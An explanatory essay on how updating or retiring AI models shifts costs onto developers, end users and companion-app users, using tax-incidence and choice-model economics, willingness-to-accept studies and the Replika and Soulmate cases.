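# Who bears the harm when an AI model is changed or retired

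## What changes when a company updates or retires a model?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training on large amounts of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers, but most users don't have them. They use a model that stays on a company's machines, either through a chat app or through another firm's software, which calls the model over an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The company can therefore change the model or stop offering it without asking anyone.

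Companies update and retire models all the time. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that by 24 November the company had set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 and was already rolling out GPT-6.2, which some users thought was worse. Users had less than five months to get used to the model before they learned it would be retired.

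### Where behaviour can change

At least nine things can change behind a product while its name stays the same, so the name is a poor guide to what is running.

New weights are the most thorough change, because they can alter tone, accuracy, refusals and answer length all at once, making the model seem like a different assistant. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats on 6 August 2026, while Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and for programming, stayed as they were. Two people using GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be using different versions. OpenAI said the update made facts more reliable and answers more focused but didn't explain how, so outsiders can only guess that the weights changed.

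Developers who use OpenAI's API can call a model by two kinds of name. "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" is a snapshot, a dated version that should not change. "gpt-5-mini" is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer version without the developer doing anything. Software that calls an alias may suddenly give different output without any change to its code, while software that calls a snapshot should behave the same until the snapshot is retired. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether the alias would outlive its snapshot and whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. It was not, because OpenAI's list of API deprecations gives both names the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026.

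A company can also change how a model talks without retraining it or altering what it knows. It does this by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation and that the user never sees. OpenAI made such an edit on 22 January 2026 to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality.

Changes to hidden settings can have a similar effect. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem after observing that users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also lowered the "Extended" setting, meant for people who want depth over speed. Those users got less reasoning than they had selected for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

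A router is software that picks which model answers each message, and it can override the user's choice. In October 2025 OpenAI described using one to send the parts of a conversation that showed signs of acute distress to a particular model. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from its quick mode to its slower reasoning mode, but kept automatic switching for safety purposes. The user sees one reply in an unfamiliar voice, perhaps during a very personal exchange, and then the usual voice returns.

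Safety filters run alongside the model and check its inputs and outputs. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring to detect when the model, acting as an agent, might have misread its instructions. If the monitoring flags a case, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation until the user reviews it. Users may find that a task stops partway or that ChatGPT refuses a request it previously answered.

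Memory is the store of facts and preferences that a product feeds to the model along with each new message. An OpenAI post on ChatGPT's memory compares three designs, from 2024, 2025 and 2026. After a redesign, users may find that the assistant has dropped an instruction or follows a summary they did not write. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person described using the older saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and called the change "really disruptive". The feature was a large part of why they had chosen ChatGPT over its rivals.

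When heavy users reach their usage limit, a product may switch them to a smaller model, so the answers get weaker later in the day. From July 2026, ChatGPT's fallback was GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which does not appear in the model menu. Since September 2026, however, OpenAI no longer moves Plus and Pro users to a lesser voice model when they reach their daily cap on voice conversations.

The last thing that can change is the channel of access, meaning the app, subscription plan, API or reseller through which a person reaches the model. A model may disappear from a user's menu while other people still use it elsewhere. A channel's rules can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version dated 21 October 2026 drops three settings, including "temperature", which controls how random the output is. A program that still sends one of them to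 that version gets an error.

### Deprecation and retirement

A company deprecates a model when it announces that it will withdraw it. People can still use the model until its retirement, the date when it stops being available through a given product or interface. Users have the time between the two to prepare, which ranges from two weeks to more than a year.

Companies do not all use the same terms. Anthropic uses both as defined here. OpenAI's API pages use "shutdown" for retirement, while AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers the models that Amazon's cloud business sells, uses "Legacy" and "End-of-Life". Microsoft's usage is the most likely to mislead, because its documentation calls a model deprecated when existing customers can still use it but new customers cannot, while its API returns the value "Deprecated" for a model that no longer works at all.

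A company can retire a model from its app and its API on different dates. OpenAI set 26 August 2026 as the last day of its reasoning model o3 in ChatGPT and 11 December 2026 as its last day in the API. GPT-4o, whose removal from ChatGPT in February 2026 caused the best-known dispute of this kind, stays in the API until January 2027. GPT-4.5 left the API first, on 14 July 2025 according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and stayed in ChatGPT for almost another year. Dates can also differ between plans within one app. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep GPT-4o in their custom assistants for seven weeks after it was removed from ordinary chats.

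These split dates probably exist partly because retiring a model can break a customer's software but not a chat app. The software requests a model by name from the API, so after retirement the request fails and the software may fail with it. When OpenAI moved old GPT-4o conversations to newer models, the app kept working. That makes it easier for a company to drop a model from the app, although a person who has talked to it every evening may feel the switch more sharply than any programmer does.

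When a company retires a model, users lose access to it, but the company usually still has the weights. Caswell (2026) reported in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that some models leave the app but keep running behind the scenes. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

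### From the provider to the end user

Many people who depend on a model have no dealings with the company that made it. The provider trains the model and sells access to it. Cloud resellers such as Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud offer it to their own customers. App builders rent it from a provider or a reseller and build it into products under their own brands. End users buy those products or come across them.

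Each company that sells access to a model sets some of its own terms for retiring it. Anthropic ended Claude Haiku 3 on its own API on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud kept the model open to existing customers until 23 August, according to its *Partner model deprecations*. A reseller can also stop earlier than the provider. Microsoft ended one GPT-4o snapshot on its standard service on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before the date OpenAI set for its own API.

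Cloud platforms also differ in what happens on the day a model is retired. At AWS, requests to a model past its end date fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider, and AWS does not migrate customers automatically. Microsoft's standard service upgrades customers automatically by default, so their software keeps running on a different model. Customers can switch this off, in which case their software stops working at retirement, and those who reserve their own capacity must migrate by hand. An outright failure is damaging, but the app builder learns of it at once. After a silent upgrade, an end user may be the first to notice a problem.

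Platforms that offer a model pass news of its retirement on to their own customers. Make, a platform for building automated workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, told its customers to change the model's name in their code and to review the instructions they had written, since the replacement follows instructions more precisely.

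Retiring a model can affect companies that don't buy directly from its provider, as in this invented example. A provider, Alder, announces that it will retire its model Alder 3 in June and emails its direct customers. One customer, a cloud company that resells Alder 3, decides to stop offering it in September. A six-person firm rents the model from the cloud company to run Tenantline, an app that drafts letters for housing associations. The firm has spent two years fitting its instructions to Alder 3.

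It tries Alder 4 on 200 old cases, and most of the letters are better. But Alder 3 used to add the emergency phone number to letters about urgent repairs without being told to. Alder 4 leaves it out because it follows the instructions, which never mention the number. Two developers spend three weeks finding gaps like this one, but they miss the letters about gas. The housing association sees a line in a newsletter about an improved model, and in October a tenant with a faulty boiler gets a letter without the emergency number. The tenant has never heard of Alder, has no contract with Alder or the cloud company, and received none of the emails.

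### Why providers retire models

Storing a model is cheap, but serving it is expensive because specialised chips (GPUs) must hold its weights in memory even when few people use it. In its 2025 commitments, Anthropic called retirement "currently necessary" for releasing new models, saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models served. On that account, a model with few remaining users still takes up a large share of capacity. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, describing them as older models "with limited usage" and saying that it wanted to serve its newer ones better. A model's size also matters. Techzine quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on GPT-4.5 needing "a lot of GPUs".

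Companies give other reasons for retiring models. OpenAI has said that a shorter list makes it easier for developers to choose, and OpenAI (2026) said it was ending GPT-4o in ChatGPT to concentrate on the models that most people use. Companies can also have to withdraw a model for safety reasons, sometimes at short notice.

The capacity argument comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic gave no figures for it. It is plausible, but "necessary" may be too strong, because several companies will keep an old model running for a customer who pays enough. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* describes a period of extended access before a model's end in which users "should expect higher pricing". A large business can therefore sometimes pay to keep using a model, but a single subscriber has no such offer.

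### What people lose

The most obvious losses are financial. They include higher prices during an old model's last months, staff time spent on the move, and sometimes an investment that does not carry over. For example, when OpenAI retires a model from its API, customers also lose access to any versions they fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples.

A replacement model can disrupt people's work even if it is better on average, because methods that worked with the old model may stop giving the same results. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle changes may affect workflows. Retiring a model can also hinder research, since scientists need the original to repeat an experiment on it or compare it with its successors. Anthropic lists this among the downsides of retiring its models.

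Attachment is harder to measure. People get used to the way a particular model talks, and OpenAI acknowledges that losing it can be disappointing, especially for someone who relied on it in stressful moments. Some people also lose a choice, even if the replacement serves them well, because they had picked one model over the others on offer and the company has now replaced it with one they didn't pick. Microsoft tells customers who ask for an exception to a retirement date that it won't grant one.

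## How can one work out who carries the cost?

When a company retires a model, the person who first bears the cost may pass it on to others. A developer who spends three weeks adapting an app to the replacement can charge customers more, absorb the expense, or leave some of the faults for users to find. Economists call the way a cost is finally divided its incidence, and they developed most of the theory by studying taxes.

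### Where a tax ends up

Suppose a government collects a $1 tax from shops on every jar of honey they sell. If the shops respond by charging 80 cents more, shoppers carry 80% of the tax, even though the shops pay it to the government. A short history by the tutoring company Varsity Tutors traces this insight to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that landlords often bore the real burden of property taxes because their tenants negotiated lower rents. In 1890 Alfred Marshall introduced the supply-and-demand diagram, which let economists work out how buyers and sellers share a tax.

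The split depends on how easily each side can go elsewhere. According to EconPort's *Elasticity and the Incidence of a Tax*, the burden tends to fall on the side with "the least attractive options elsewhere". Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity that people buy or sell changes when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% price rise makes shoppers buy 0.5% less honey, the elasticity of demand is 0.5. (It is strictly a negative number, but the minus sign is usually dropped in this calculation.)

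The formula takes only a few steps, which McGraw Hill's *Elasticity and tax incidence* sets out for students. The rise in what buyers pay and the fall in what sellers keep must add up to the tax. Buyers and sellers must also cut back by the same quantity, since every jar sold is a jar bought. To make buyers cut back by 4%, their price has to rise by 4% divided by the elasticity of demand. To make sellers cut back by 4%, the price they keep has to fall by 4% divided by the elasticity of supply. The two burdens are therefore in inverse proportion to the two elasticities, as Eisenhauer (2022), in *Price Elasticity, Tax Incidence, and Sales Volume*, showed with algebra. That gives:

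buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, buyers carry 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the tax. If honey cost $10 before the $1 tax, buyers now pay $10.80 and sellers keep $9.80. The 8% rise for buyers cuts purchases by 4%, and the 2% fall for sellers cuts supply by 4%, so supply still matches demand. If the elasticities were swapped, buyers would carry 20%.

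### What carries over to AI models

People with few substitutes bear more of the harm when a model is retired, just as they bear more of a tax. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails can switch to another one in an afternoon. Someone who has spent two years fitting their work to how one model behaves, or who talks to it every night, may find nothing similar. A year's notice also lets people find alternatives that they couldn't find in two weeks.

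The same reasoning applies at each step between the provider and the end user. The six-person firm behind Tenantline, the invented app that drafts letters for housing associations, had to spend three weeks adapting it to a new model. If the housing associations can easily move to a rival app, the firm can't raise its price and has to pay for the work itself. If they would struggle to leave, it can charge them for it. The tenant whose letter lacked the emergency number never chose the app and couldn't leave it, so that harm stayed with the tenant.

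The tax formula doesn't apply here. Buyers and sellers share a tax because the price moves, but when a company retires a model, the subscription price usually stays the same while the product gets better for some people and worse for others. A subscriber who values the new version at $15 a month less than the old one carries the whole $15 unless the company gives something back. Cancelling would pass some of the loss to the company, but the subscriber would also lose whatever they still liked about the service, and free users have no payment to withhold.

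The tax formula also describes a market with many competing sellers, none of which can set the price. Only a few companies make the strongest AI models, and no rival can sell an exact copy of a model whose weights its developer keeps private.

The harm from retiring a model is also not a fixed sum to be divided. A $1 tax costs the buyer and seller a total of $1 on each jar they still trade, whereas a company that saves $1 by retiring a model might cause losses of 10 cents or $10. Elasticities can indicate which users a retirement will hurt most, but someone has to measure their losses directly to find out how large they are.

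### The value of an option that disappears

Economists often estimate the loss from a withdrawn option with a logit model, a statistical model of how people choose from a list. In its simplest form, each option has an average value that is the same for everyone, plus a random part that varies by person and occasion. Each person picks the option with the highest total for them on that occasion.

*Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula for consumer surplus in this model. Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it, and here it is:

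expected surplus = (1/a) × ln(sum of exp(V) over all the options) + a constant

V is the average value of an option in units of utility, the model's measure of satisfaction, and a is the value of one dollar in the same units. If a is 0.1, then $10 is worth one unit of utility. An option's share of all choices, s, equals its own exp(V) divided by the sum. Taking that option off the list therefore shrinks the sum to (1 − s) times its old size. Subtracting the new surplus from the old one removes the constant and leaves:

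average loss = (1/a) × ln(1/(1 − s))

Suppose that a is 0.1 and s is 0.1%, the share of users who, according to OpenAI, were still choosing GPT-4o each day before it left ChatGPT. The average loss is then 10 × ln(1/0.999), or about one cent per user per choice. Removing an option with a 10% share would cost users an average of $1.05 per choice, and removing one with a 50% share would cost them $6.93.

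The one-cent loss is an average over all users. On any given occasion, 999 out of 1,000 would have picked something else anyway, and the one who wanted the old model loses about $10. In this simple model, that person is chosen at random each time, so the losses even out across users over a few years.

Real users don't choose models at random. Suppose people choose a model once a month, and the same person in every 1,000 always picks the old one. When it is retired, that person loses $50 a month, or $600 a year, and the other 999 lose nothing. The average loss is only five cents a month, and the old model's share is still 0.1%. But if the service has 100 million users, 100,000 people each lose $600 a year, for a total of $60 million.

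The logit formula can produce a loss of this size if one applies it to the devoted user alone. A person who picks the old model 99 times out of 100 has an s of 0.99, so their loss is 10 × ln(100), or about $46 per choice. The mistake is to use a share averaged over devoted and indifferent users. Economists can avoid it with a mixed logit model, which lets tastes differ from person to person, but to fit one well they need records of the same people's choices over time. For a chatbot, the company has those records and outsiders generally don't.

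The simple model is also unrealistic about what people do when the option they would have chosen disappears. In that model, they spread over the remaining options in proportion to how popular those already are, so someone who picked a warm, talkative AI model would be as likely as anyone else to settle for a terse one.

A usage share gives a rough idea of how many people a retirement affects, but little idea of how badly it affects each of them. A daily share can also undercount those people, because someone who uses a model once a week is counted on only one day in seven.

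### Asking people what a loss is worth

The $50 in that example was invented. To get a real figure, researchers can ask people the most they would pay to keep something (willingness to pay) or the least they would accept to give it up (willingness to accept). In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, Horowitz and McConnell (2000) reviewed 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates and coffee mugs to hunting licences. They found that willingness to accept was on average around seven times willingness to pay.

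Substitutes explain part of the gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to give it up. If a shop sells identical mugs for $5, nobody needs much more than $5 to part with theirs, but there is no such ceiling for a thing that nobody can replace. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that a lack of substitutes could in theory make the gap very large. Horowitz and McConnell doubted that this was enough to explain the gap. On Hanemann's theory, a person who wants three times as much to sell a mug as they would pay for one should spend about $67 of a $100 lottery win on mugs, and nobody does that. In *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993), a substitute narrowed the gap but did not close it, perhaps because people dislike losing what they already have.

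*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) found a smaller gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up in studies that gave them a reason to answer truthfully, and among people who had experience valuing the good in a real market. Hardly anyone has sold their access to a chatbot, so the amounts people say in surveys that they would accept for it are probably too high.

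Even so, there is a good case for using willingness to accept when a company withdraws a model, because the user already has it and is about to lose it. The amount people would pay also depends on what they can afford. A person with $10 left at the end of the month can't offer $50 to keep a model, however much they would miss it.

Researchers can give people a reason to answer honestly by attaching real consequences to their answers. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI, had participants talk with four AI assistants and, after each conversation, bid the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to that assistant. The researchers then picked one of the four at random. If a participant's bid was at least what that assistant cost to provide, they got the subscription at that cost, and otherwise nothing happened. Since a bid could not change the price, people had no reason to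 bid low and miss something they wanted, or to bid high and risk overpaying. Because the bids were for particular assistants, they are also more useful for studying retirement than questions about AI in general.

### Paying people to quit Facebook

The best evidence on how much people must be paid to give up a digital service comes from a study of Facebook users. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered American users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month. To make the offers real, they carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200. The median user needed about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to show whether the value had fallen.

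As the theory predicts for substitutes, people who also used Instagram or YouTube valued Facebook less. In a laboratory with European students, the median participant had to be paid €536 to go without WhatsApp for a month, but only 18 cents to go without Skype. The highest figures came from a separate, hypothetical survey in which the economists asked people about losing a whole category of service for a year. The median was $17,530 for all search engines and $322 for all social media. Someone who loses one search engine can use another, and similarly, losing one AI model is very different from losing every chatbot.

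Averages from such experiments can leave out the people who would lose most. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, ran auctions that paid the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid to close their Facebook account. In one auction, 133 students bid for a year without Facebook. The average bid was $2,076 and the median was $200, but the researchers excluded 41 students who refused to name a price and two who asked for more than $50,000. Counting these 43 among those who valued Facebook most would have raised the median to $600.

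People may also ask for too much. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to leave for four weeks. In a sample weighted to resemble Facebook's American users, the median answer was $100 and the average was $180. The researchers then paid some of them $102 to leave. Those who left became slightly happier, and about 80% agreed that leaving had been good for them. Leaving also lowered the price people asked for another four weeks away by up to 14%.

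If chatbot users are similar, estimates made before a model disappears will be somewhat too high. But the 14% correction is small, and it comes only from people who had asked for less than $102. The 39% who wanted more, and presumably had more to lose, kept their accounts. The people who left Facebook had also agreed to leave for four weeks in exchange for money, whereas someone whose model disappears has usually agreed to nothing and can't expect it back.

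### What chatbots are worth to their users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) have since asked the same question about generative AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026, asking each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $98 in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026, while the median user would have needed about $3 in 2025 and about $11 in 2026.

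The economists multiplied the average by 115 million users and 12 months to estimate a total consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Two of them had earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, which Marginal Revolution quoted in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the total reached $183 billion in July 2026. All of the increase since March came from growth in the number of users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

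The total doesn't show who would lose what, but the gap between the median and the average gives some idea. Half of users would accept about the price of lunch to give up every chatbot for a month, while 12% turned down $500. The economists capped each loss at $500, so that 12% contributes about $60 to the average of $124.50, or roughly half. Their real losses may be much larger.

Some user characteristics help predict who values access most. The median value regular users put on access was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, and people who used AI at work valued it about $9 more. A paid subscription added only about $3 after the economists allowed for the other differences. A company that looks after its subscribers first may therefore miss many of the people who would lose most.

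These figures are hypothetical, as nobody received any money, and they concern the loss of every AI tool. People who lose one model still have all the others, so the figures are far above what a retirement would cost most of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and thought the average user might easily substitute one tool for another. That may not be true of the 12%. The figures also cover only one month without AI, and the economists noted that a year without it might cost people more than 12 times as much.

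### Whether a dollar counts the same for everyone

Adding up losses in dollars treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, although losing $40 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Economists can allow for this by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight, which is higher for people on lower incomes. One simple rule sets the weight at the average income divided by the person's own. If the average is $40,000, someone who earns $20,000 has a weight of 2 and someone who earns $80,000 has a weight of 0.5.

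Suppose a company replaces a model, and 1,000 users who earn $80,000 gain $3 each from the new one, while 50 users who earn $20,000 lose $40 each. The unweighted gains total $3,000 and the losses $2,000, so the change looks worthwhile. If each dollar is given a weight of 0.5 for the higher earners and 2 for the lower earners, the gains count as $1,500 and the losses as $4,000, and the change does more harm than good.

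The choice of weights is a moral judgement. Someone who cared more about poverty could square the ratio and use weights of 4 and 0.25. Some economists prefer not to use weights, because they think governments can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and benefits. That argument seems weaker for a retired model, since the company has no tax system and the 50 users get nothing unless the company decides to pay them.

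Income may also be the wrong basis for the weights. In the 2026 survey, it was only weakly related to how much people valued chatbots. A well-paid person who lives alone and talks to a model every evening could lose more than a poorer person with many friends. One could give extra weight to isolation or illness, but those are harder to measure.

### Why posts are not people

Some harms are hard to put a price on, so if people stop sleeping after a model disappears, it makes more sense to count the people affected. Epidemiologists, who study how illness spreads through populations, also use the word "incidence", but they mean the number of new cases among people at risk over a given period.

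Suppose 10,000 people regularly use a model on the day it is retired, and 200 of them already have insomnia. The other 9,800 are at risk of developing it, and if 294 of them do within three months, the incidence is 3%. Some would have developed insomnia anyway, so a researcher also needs a comparison group. If the incidence over the same months was 2% among similar people who kept their model, the retirement probably caused the extra one percentage point, or about 98 of the 294 cases.

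Much of the public evidence about retired models consists of posts on forums and social media. The number of posts isn't the number of cases, because one person can write 50 posts and some of the writers may never have used the model. The posts also don't show how many people were at risk, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

Counting posts can overstate or understate the harm. If 400 people wrote 3,000 angry posts, a company could say that 400 is a tiny number, and a campaigner could say that 3,000 posts show a crisis. If half of the people affected posted, 800 were affected, and if one in 20 did, 8,000 were. Nobody can tell which is right from the posts alone. People who post may also be more attached to the model than those who don't, so their accounts may describe the worst cases.

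Users' posts are good evidence that a kind of harm exists and of what it is like. To find out how common it is, researchers need to sample from all of a model's users, whether or not they complain, and question the same people before and after the model is retired. Outsiders would struggle to do this without the company's help, since only the company has a full list of users.

### An incidence table

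A table can show the losses from changing or retiring a model, with a row for each group and columns for the number of people exposed and the loss per person. The number exposed should include everyone who relied on the model, directly or through another product, not only those who complained. The loss per person should cover both the typical loss and the largest ones, in dollars where that makes sense. People whom a withdrawal protects should be recorded as having a gain.

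The last column lists whoever could bear the harm most easily, who may bear none of it now. In the Tenantline case, the tenant bore the harm from the missing phone number. The provider could have run the old model for a few months longer, or told its customers which of the old model's behaviors the new one lacked. Either would probably have cost less than leaving every app builder to find the gaps alone.

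| Group | Number exposed | Loss per person | Who could absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of companion apps, which offer a continuing relationship with an AI character | | | |
| People attached to one model in a general chatbot | | | |
| People who use a model for their own work | | | |
| Developers and businesses that build on a model | | | |
| End users of those businesses' products | | | |
| Researchers who need the original model | | | |
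| People whom a withdrawal protects | | | |

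## What do people lose when an AI companion is altered or shut down?

The first row of that table covers people who use companion apps. The app sells them a relationship, so a change in how the AI character behaves can take away most of what they valued, even if the rest of the app improves. The best-documented case is Replika.

### Replika in 2023

Replika is a chat app in which each user talks to an AI character whose looks and personality they can customise. Basic conversation was free, and a subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make the character a friend, mentor, partner or spouse, and have erotic role-play with it. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their character.

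On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company then tightened its age checks and, without warning users, removed erotic role-play worldwide. Characters that used to flirt back now said "let's change the subject". Even people on the free version, who had never had the feature, complained that their character's personality had changed.

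Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Many wrote on Reddit and Discord about rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let users go back to the old version of their companion, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. The chief executive said the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app was still banned there in September 2026, according to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

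The Italian order was meant to protect children in one country, but adults in every country lost the feature. Luka presumably found it simpler and safer to remove it for everyone than to run two versions of the app. Monthly subscribers could at least cancel, but someone who had just spent $299.99 on a lifetime subscription had no future payments to withhold.

### What people wrote before and after

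The sudden change gave researchers a natural experiment, letting them compare people before and after an event the researchers didn't control. De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, posts rose from 93 a day to 374. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141 and positive ones from 24 to 60, though many that seemed positive mocked Replika or recalled the old companion.

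The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in February 2023 and stayed high for nearly a month. To check whether something else had caused the rise, the researchers also looked at the same weeks of 2022 and at a different Replika update in June 2023. The share hardly moved in 2022 and fell slightly after the June update.

Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. They found that 65 were explicitly sad, 60 blamed changes to Replika for the sadness, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. The software's count of sad posts therefore overstates the grief, but most of the sadness in the posts they read was about the update.

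In 2026 De Freitas and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles reports that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days on either side of two updates, the one to Replika and the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. In both communities, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

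The rise may have been bigger for Replika because people join the app to have a relationship. But OpenAI had also announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users found their companions changed without warning. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the type of product and how much from the surprise.

Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These percentages cover only posts about loss, so they don't measure how common such language was across all posts or among users. In the earlier Replika study, a search of all posts for such language found four mentions before the update (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%), a fivefold rise in the rate from a very low level. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from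 three to 321, far more than the number that mentioned mental health.

### Whether it is still the same companion

After the update, Replika's characters still remembered their users and could still talk about anything except sex. De Freitas and colleagues proposed that so many people felt they had lost someone because of identity discontinuity, the sense that the character was no longer the same one. Psychologists had already found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their morals and personality, and less by their memories. An AI companion that remembers a user's birthday but has turned cold may therefore seem like someone else.

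Researchers asked 101 Replika users on Reddit to rate eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member. The users rated Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only the family member. Another 120 users imagined that various things they liked would cease to exist. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing a favourite app or car, but to mourn Replika more.

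Both groups came from Replika's online communities, and the company's chief executive helped recruit the second, so they were probably some of Replika's keenest users. For their two main experiments, the researchers instead used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept only those who had used a companion app. They randomly assigned each person to imagine one version of an update to their own companion.

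In the first experiment, which had 320 participants, some imagined that the companion had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others imagined that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that the company would let users go back to the original. The second experiment, with 302 participants, tested improvements. In one version, the companion understood emotions better and stayed on topic. In another, it had become so capable that it was talking to more than 8,000 other people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them, an idea borrowed from the film *Her*.

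| Imagined update | Average mourning score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Better at understanding language | 21 |
| In love with over 600 other users | 40 |

Participants agreed that both improved companions were technically more capable, but they still mourned the old one, especially when the new one loved other people. The option to go back reduced distress over a cold companion by about 12 points. It also made people a little sadder when nothing had changed, perhaps because they began to suspect a hidden difference. Even with the option, a cold companion caused much more mourning than no update at all, and the researchers concluded that companies would do better to avoid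 such changes.

Participants also rated how much the companion had lost its identity and how much less they valued the app. In the first experiment, perceived loss of identity statistically accounted for about 31 points of mourning, nearly all of the gap between people with a cold companion and people with an unchanged one. It also accounted for about 37 points on the scale for valuing the app less. In the second experiment, perceived loss of identity was again associated with mourning and with valuing the app less.

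This is good evidence that a change in the companion's behaviour caused the expected mourning, because people were randomly assigned to imagine different updates. It is weaker evidence that the change did so by making people feel that the companion's identity was lost. People answered all the questions on one page, and someone who disliked the update could have agreed with every negative statement. The updates were also imaginary. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbots and relationships, describes a survey of Replika users soon after the real update. Those who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This fits the experiments, although a survey can't show whether the feeling of changed identity came before the distress.

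### When the service closes

Replika's users could still open the app and argue with their altered companions, but users of Soulmate, another companion app, lost theirs completely when its developer shut it down in September 2023. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks of Syracuse University asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most found it a complicated emotional and technical experience and described it as a death, either literally or metaphorically. Users often worked out with their companions what to do about the coming shutdown, and most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate on another platform.

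Syracuse University says that a few people in the Soulmate study were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and that many turned to forums to comfort one another. Banks worried that people whose loss nobody recognises may go through deep grief with no support. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found that several studies of lost AI companions report it. The Soulmate study included only 58 people, all of whom chose to write about their loss, so it describes the range of reactions well but can't show how common each one was.

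Children had less say in what happened to Moxie, a small blue robot that Embodied designed to help them practise skills such as taking turns and making eye contact. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* says that Embodied made the $799 robot with autistic children in mind. The company ran short of money after funding suddenly fell through, and announced that it would close. Moxie relied on Embodied's servers, which went offline on 30 January 2025.

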